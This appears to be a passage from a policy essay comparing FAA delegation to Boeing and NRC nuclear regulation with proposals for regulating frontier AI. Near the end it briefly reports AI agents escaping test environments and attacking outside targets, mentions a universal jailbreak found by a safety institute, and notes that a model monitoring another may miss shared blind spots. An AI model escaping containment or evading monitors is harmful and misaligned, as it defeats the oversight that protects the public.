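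One rival explanation is that Boeing deceived the agency. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides on pilot training, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. The pilots had learned in 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed and did not tell the group, which then left MCAS out of its training report. Airline manuals and training left it out too. Boeing had a strong motive, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. The international panel also found that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

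Boeing's admitted deception of the FAA counts against capture, since the company would have had little reason to lie to an agency it controlled. But the deception concerned training, and does not explain why FAA engineers accepted a design that relied on one sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers had not. The deception also does not explain why the MAX kept flying after the FAA's own analysts had forecast more crashes. A jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot charged over the deception.

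The other rival explanation is that the FAA had too few people who understood the aircraft. The panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the MAX, as the Insurance Journal (2019) reported, and said these specialists knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The FAA had at first kept the approval of MCAS for itself but later handed it to Boeing. In a second report in February 2021, the inspector general found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash. He also found that Boeing's ODA did not give its members enough independence from the company.

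The shortage of expertise probably explains the approval best, and the deception explains why pilots knew so little. Capture better fits the months after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA knew about the danger and still deferred to Boeing's timetable. The explanations also overlap. An industry that lobbies for delegation is asking the agency to do less of the work itself, and agency engineers who stop doing the work lose the skill to check it.

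### Reform, the door plug and the decision of July 2026

Congress chose to repair the system with a December 2020 law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA a say over who joins an ODA. The law also bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. That check might have caught the error over MCAS.

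On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, found that Boeing workers had removed the plug for a repair and refitted it without its four bolts. It blamed the company's training and oversight and also faulted the FAA's enforcement.

The design of the plug was sound, so this failure concerned the airworthiness certificate of a single aircraft. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing those certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, so the FAA itself had certified the Alaska aircraft, whose missing bolts were hidden behind a cabin panel. Taking over the certificates from Boeing did not make up for weak supervision of the factory.

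In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 it restored the power for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The decision covers only individual aircraft built to designs the FAA has already approved. It gives Boeing no new power over design approval, the stage at which MCAS went wrong. Opponents of delegation may still cite the decision as proof that the FAA has forgotten the crashes.

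### Airline safety as a case for approval

Supporters of approval regulation draw the opposite lesson from the FAA. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes adapting the FAA's process to frontier AI, calls that process "remarkably successful" because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication, with over ten million flights a year.

That figure is now out of date. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, 64 of them on the airliner. Adding those 64 brings the number to 66, which is still fewer than one death for every two million flights. The collision was a failure of air traffic management, which the FAA also runs, and had nothing to do with the airliner's design. A bigger problem is that the statistic covers only American aviation, so it leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in crashes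 of a model the FAA had approved. Even so, the international panel put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and credited certification with a major role. Pilot training and crash investigation also deserve some credit, so the record does not show how much certification alone improves safety.

*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme covering any model whose planned training exceeds a large computing threshold. Before training, the developer would need authorisation and would have to describe the model, forecast how its abilities would grow and agree to security measures. The regulator would monitor the training, and during it would work with the developer to draw up a certification basis and a plan of experiments, as the FAA does with Boeing. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.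 An approved model would get a "deployment card" setting out how the developer may release it, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

The proposal acknowledges that a company might use a model internally without approval, that the computation threshold might catch harmless models, and that nobody yet has a full list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them. The lack of requirements and tests is the most serious obstacle, because the FAA's process consists largely of checking a design against existing rules.

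### Who understands the product

AI companies, like Boeing, hold most of the expertise and test their own products. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that outside evaluators get access to a model when the company allows it, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. In effect, frontier AI companies already certify their own products, but no agency grants them that power or can take it back.

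Aviation has other protections that limit the damage when delegation fails. Its technical standards are mostly settled, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations finds no settled science for assessing frontier models. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not approve aircraft, so it can blame the FAA without blaming itself. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent in AI, a California law that makes the largest developers report serious incidents within 15 days. That law relies on companies to report on themselves, which is a poor substitute for an independent inquiry.

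Foreign regulators can also ground an aircraft, as China and Europe did before the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute has begun to play a small part of this role for AI, though it has no power to stop a release. Gadinis notes that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the model's safeguards) and published the result.

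Boeing made the MAX's MCAS much more powerful during development, and parts of the FAA went on judging the earlier version. This problem has little to do with capture, but it could also arise with AI, whose developers change their models far more often. An AI regulator that reviewed each update separately could approve a series of small changes without noticing their combined effect, as happened under the rule for changed aircraft designs.

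### A FINRA for frontier AI

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered a regulator that would have drawn openly on the companies' expertise. It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, under which an AI regulator would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal days earlier. Under his plan, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised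 Hassabis's plan, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter of the general idea.

Capture is an obvious worry when rival companies agree on their own regulator. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed answer. It proposes a board on which independent members have a majority of two or three. FINRA's own board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. The government supervisor would decide which companies the rules cover, and could write a rule itself if the board failed to. Full-time staff would examine the companies. A levy on providers of computing power would pay for the regulator, so that no developer controlled its funding.

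Those examiners would be more independent than Boeing's delegates, who work for the company they assess. They might also be more expert than a federal agency's staff. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much.

The board is the weak point, because Thomas would require each independent member to win a majority of the industry members' votes as well as the independents'. That gives the companies a veto over the people meant to restrain them. He expects companies to want their rivals scrutinised, but a handful of firms that deal with each other constantly could just as easily agree to be lenient with everyone. Such an agreement is much harder to reach at FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms.

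The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took before 2008 from the issuers whose bonds they rated. It proposes funding standard-setting only with non-industry money and spending the companies' money on shared testing equipment. Gadinis objects to government control. Since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he argues, the president can dismiss the head of any federal regulator except the Federal Reserve, so an AI agency would serve whoever is president. Thomas accepts the premise but thinks a private board would avoid the problem. It would do so only partly, because the supervisor in his proposal could veto board members and would have to approve every rule.

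Ball proposes several private certifiers that would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so the system would not rely on a single board. A developer that met its certifier's heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, though not from civil rights or consumer protection law. Competition might keep certifiers expert and quick, and the government could compare their results. But a developer could also shop for the most lenient certifier, a problem similar to what went wrong with credit ratings. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on the government being able to tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one, which takes the kind of expertise the FAA lacked with MCAS. A developer that feared any scrutiny could also stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits.

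Administration officials circulated a draft executive order for the plan in August, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* (2026). In mid-September Gadinis still listed the Treasury's version among the live proposals. By then Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

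By early December no order had created the FINRA-style body. The administration had not publicly dropped the idea, but it was working on the accord instead. On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is weaker than the arrangement that failed at Boeing. Boeing's delegates act on the FAA's authority, which the agency can withdraw and partly did in 2019. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, and the accord gives no agency the power to block a model that the auditor finds unsafe.

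## The NRC: did a safety agency stop an industry from building?

In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed an AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Blake Scholl, the founder of the supersonic aircraft company Boom, replied that the NRC had blocked nuclear power. At first sight, the history of reactor orders supports him. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors before the NRC opened in 1975, but only two of the reactors they have ordered since then have produced power.

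### A remedy for suspected capture

Congress created the NRC because it distrusted the agency's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which from 1954 both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026), a history of attempts to reform the NRC, describes an early conflict between the two jobs. In 1956 the AEC's chairman told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, before the agency had finished reviewing it. The AEC then granted the construction permit, although its independent safety committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, but no radiation escaped.

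A 1974 law split the AEC, giving promotion to a new energy research agency and safety to the NRC. The AEC was probably not captured under Carpenter and Moss's standard, since Congress had told it to promote the industry. The split left many of the same people in place, and in 1979 a presidential commission still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key NRC offices.

### The case for overcaution

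After the split, nobody at the NRC was responsible for the electricity that a delayed reactor would have produced. Utilities often burned coal instead. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03, counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could not consider cost when deciding what counts as adequate protection, but could when requiring more than that.

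The NRC's radiation rules rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, so that no dose is entirely safe. The agency sets legal maximums and also requires operators to keep exposure below them "as low as reasonably achievable." The engineer Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that this requirement has no natural stopping point, because if a better design made nuclear power cheaper, its owner could afford more protection, which would then become "reasonable" and use up the saving. In 2021 the NRC conceded that it is generally impossible to tell whether very low doses cause any disease, but it kept the model.

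The NRC also bills applicants by the hour for its reviews, and in 1990 Congress told it to recover at least 90 per cent of its budget through fees. President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025) criticizes "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". I doubt that the fees are much of a motive for delay, because Congress sets the agency's budget and slow reviews earn it no profit. But under hourly billing, applicants pay more when the agency is indecisive. The NRC's fees also came without the deadlines that critics blame for haste at the FDA.

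NuScale's application shows how slow and expensive it could be to get a reactor design approved. The company submitted its design for a small reactor at the end of 2016. The NRC finished the technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application, which ran to about 12,000 pages. All of this came before anyone could build the reactor at a particular site.

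According to Trump's order, between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978, the order says, two have entered commercial operation.

### Why the orders stopped

The NRC can authorise a reactor only if someone applies to build it. Utilities placed their last orders of the period in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the 1973 oil shock. It then grew less than half as fast, leaving utilities with far more capacity on order than they needed.

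Approvals had also slowed before the NRC existed. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970 under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had a mandate to promote reactors. The AEC's caseload had grown sixfold, while its staff had grown by only 50%.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980 and tightened its requirements for plants already under construction. At Beaver Valley, also in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, while the second, which received its permit in 1974, took thirteen.

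Delay and high interest rates each made the other more expensive. At an illustrative rate of 12 per cent, a dollar borrowed when construction starts grows to a debt of about $2 after six years and $4.40 after thirteen. A regulator that adds years to a project therefore adds much more to its cost when interest rates are very high, as they were in the early 1980s. This is one reason nobody can neatly divide the blame between the NRC and the economy.

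*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" items such as engineering services and site supervision. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers at recent sites were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. These results do not rule out NRC rules as a cause of the "soft" costs, because redrawing plans to satisfy a new rule is also counted as engineering and supervision.

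The 2000s are a better test because companies did apply this time. By 2010 they had asked to build 28 reactors. The NRC licensed 14 of them, and companies completed two. Companies dropped most of the others because shale gas was cheap and demand was weak. In South Carolina, the owners of two half-built reactors gave up in 2017 after their contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The two finished reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were about seven years late and cost roughly $35 billion, more than twice the original budget. The NRC was partly responsible for the delay and overrun, because its new combined licence fixed the design before construction and 180 small changes each had to go through the agency's amendment process. NuScale's first project was also cancelled, in 2023, after the expected price of its power had risen by more than half and too few utilities had signed up to buy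 it.

Other countries have had similar trouble without the NRC. France began building its Flamanville 3 reactor in 2007, expecting to finish in 2012, and connected it to the grid in December 2024 at about four times the planned cost. But *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose far more in the United States than in France during the main building years, and fell in South Korea. Critics replied that the study left out interest and relied on unaudited Korean figures. South Korea also had the advantage of building similar reactors repeatedly with the same firms, but in 2012 investigators there discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

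The NRC probably made American reactors much slower and more expensive to build. Scholl's stronger claim, that the NRC blocked nuclear power, does not explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island or why companies left 12 licensed ones unfinished.

### Campaigners went around the agency

The NRC mostly fought anti-nuclear groups, whereas an agency they had captured should have given them what they wanted. Opponents used public hearings, where major interventions rose from one in 1966 to nine in 1970, and the courts. In the early 1970s a federal appeals court made the AEC carry out a full environmental analysis for each licence, which added about two years to every decision then pending.

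Opponents also used local government. Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The NRC licensed the finished plant anyway in April 1989, but its owner had already agreed to hand it over to the state for closure. The plant, which cost roughly $6 billion, never entered commercial service.

The best candidate for a case of capture by advocates is Gregory Jaczko's chairmanship of the NRC, from 2009 to 2012. Jaczko had previously worked for two of the industry's critics in Congress. He opposed the Vogtle licence, arguing that the commission had not secured binding commitments to apply the lessons of Fukushima. The other four commissioners outvoted him, so holding the chair did not allow him to block the licence.

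For AI, this makes the rules on hearings and lawsuits at least as important as who runs the agency. A campaign group or commercial rival that can delay every licence for years doesn't need to capture the agency. The NRC has now limited this source of delay. A rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year, and starts them while staff are still reviewing the application instead of afterwards.

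### Pressure from the industry and the White House

Some critics make the opposite charge, that the NRC gives in to the industry. The agency faced both charges in the 1990s. A consulting firm hired by the utilities reported in 1994 that 41 per cent of the plant employees it surveyed had seen the NRC retaliate when they refused its requests. In 1997 Congress's auditors faulted the agency for tolerating safety problems at some plants.

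The industry got the change it wanted in 1998, after its chief lobbyist complained to a Senate subcommittee and Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third. The agency replaced its inspection system with one that grades problems by their importance to safety. Carpenter and Moss would find deliberate industry pressure followed by a change in policy, but it is hard to show that the change hurt the public. A former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, praised the new system.

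The present overhaul is much larger. A 2024 law, passed with overwhelming support from both parties, required the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump's order went further. It required the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, reconsider its radiation model, and finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. Trump also fired one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, and put the agency's rules under White House review. Because of that review, the NRC can no longer release draft rules to the public before formally proposing them.

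The revision has missed its deadline. In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would run "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The agency did not complete its first major change to reactor rules under the order until October (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants may now rely on test data from military and Energy Department reactors, though they must still meet the NRC's own requirements. In November the agency narrowed the work of its safety committee, which the AEC had ignored over Fermi 1, to novel designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). On radiation, the NRC proposed in July to keep the linear model but replace the open-ended duty to reduce doses with a graded one.

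Reviews have become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11 per cent under budget. It began the review about a year before Trump's order, so the order cannot fully explain the speed. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour more nuclear power, support several of the changes but warn that making so many at once could slow the agency down and make it lose the public's trust.

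AI companies have an interest in how nuclear power is regulated because they want the electricity. In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the companies' demands, and talk of an AI arms race, are pushing governments to weaken nuclear safety standards without tested replacements. They cite industry hopes of getting 5 to 50 gigawatts from nuclear power by 2028, although a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. They also see a conflict of interest in AI companies investing in the reactor firms that will supply their power. Sam Altman, who called the NRC a great analogy for AI, chaired the reactor company Oklo until 2025. The NRC rejected Oklo's first application in 2022 for lack of information.

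This shows that AI companies had a motive, but not that they caused the changes. Utilities and reactor developers had wanted many of the changes for decades, and Congress wrote the new mandate itself. The firing of Hanson and the White House review, however, give the president more control over the NRC, regardless of who influences the president.

### A commission that the president can dismiss

Until 2026 the usual way to protect a regulator from that kind of control was to give it several commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission on 29 June in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). They reasoned that officials who make binding rules and enforce the law exercise the president's power, so the president must be able to fire them at will. The decision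 covers only that commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate ruling on the same day.

An AI commission that licensed models would almost certainly fall under the new rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein nevertheless proposed a commission that September. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) takes the NRC as a precedent and suggests five members with power to make rules, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. He would also have it weigh costs against benefits when it makes rules, which would guard against the kind of overcaution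 seen at the NRC.

Sunstein thinks Congress probably cannot make the commission independent, so he suggests the president publicly promise not to fire members without cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, and it would not bind the next president. Trump removed Hanson in 2025 while the legal protection was still in the statute, so a voluntary promise seems unlikely to stop a president who wants to remove a member.

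Congress has firmer tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority vote, before a commission can act. How well either works depends on whether companies need the commission's approval to release a model. If they need a licence, a president who fires commissioners and leaves too few to vote also stops all new releases. That would give a president who wants releases a reason to nominate people the Senate will accept. If companies may release models unless the commission objects, the same firings would leave the companies unregulated.

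### Reactors and models

An 18-month review is quick for a reactor but far too slow for a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, as Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported, and by early October it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after that model failed the company's safety tests. A reactor is also large, stays at a known address and, unlike a model, can't be copied and run elsewhere. If a reactor's approval is slow, its customers can get power from another source, but a developer whose AI model is delayed by a few months could lose its lead over a Chinese competitor.

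The NRC's way of handling changes to running plants would suit AI better than the process used at Vogtle. An operator may alter its plant without asking the NRC, provided the change does not raise the chance or consequences of an accident more than minimally. It must record its reasoning for inspectors. An AI regulator could similarly license a developer and its security arrangements, then let it update models within agreed limits. It would be hard to tell when an update had exceeded those limits, because AI developers have no data on retraining comparable to the failure rates that nuclear engineers use to estimate how a new valve affects the risk of a meltdown.

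In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued for copying the nuclear industry's working habits. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He wants layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that his evidence includes AI agents that escaped their test environments that summer and attacked outside targets. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, using more outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

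Robinson's proposal avoids much of Scholl's objection because it concerns a laboratory's daily operations and does not depend on a long review before each release. The closest precedent is the NRC's response to Three Mile Island, when it stationed two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and began collecting operating data from all the plants. Inspectors inside AI laboratories could also see models the companies never release.

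Redundancy may be harder to transfer to AI. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in 100 times, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. The backup generators at Fukushima were not independent, and in 2011 one tsunami flooded nearly all of them. AI companies increasingly use one model to monitor another. If both come from the same training process, the monitor may miss the behaviour that the first model was never trained to avoid.
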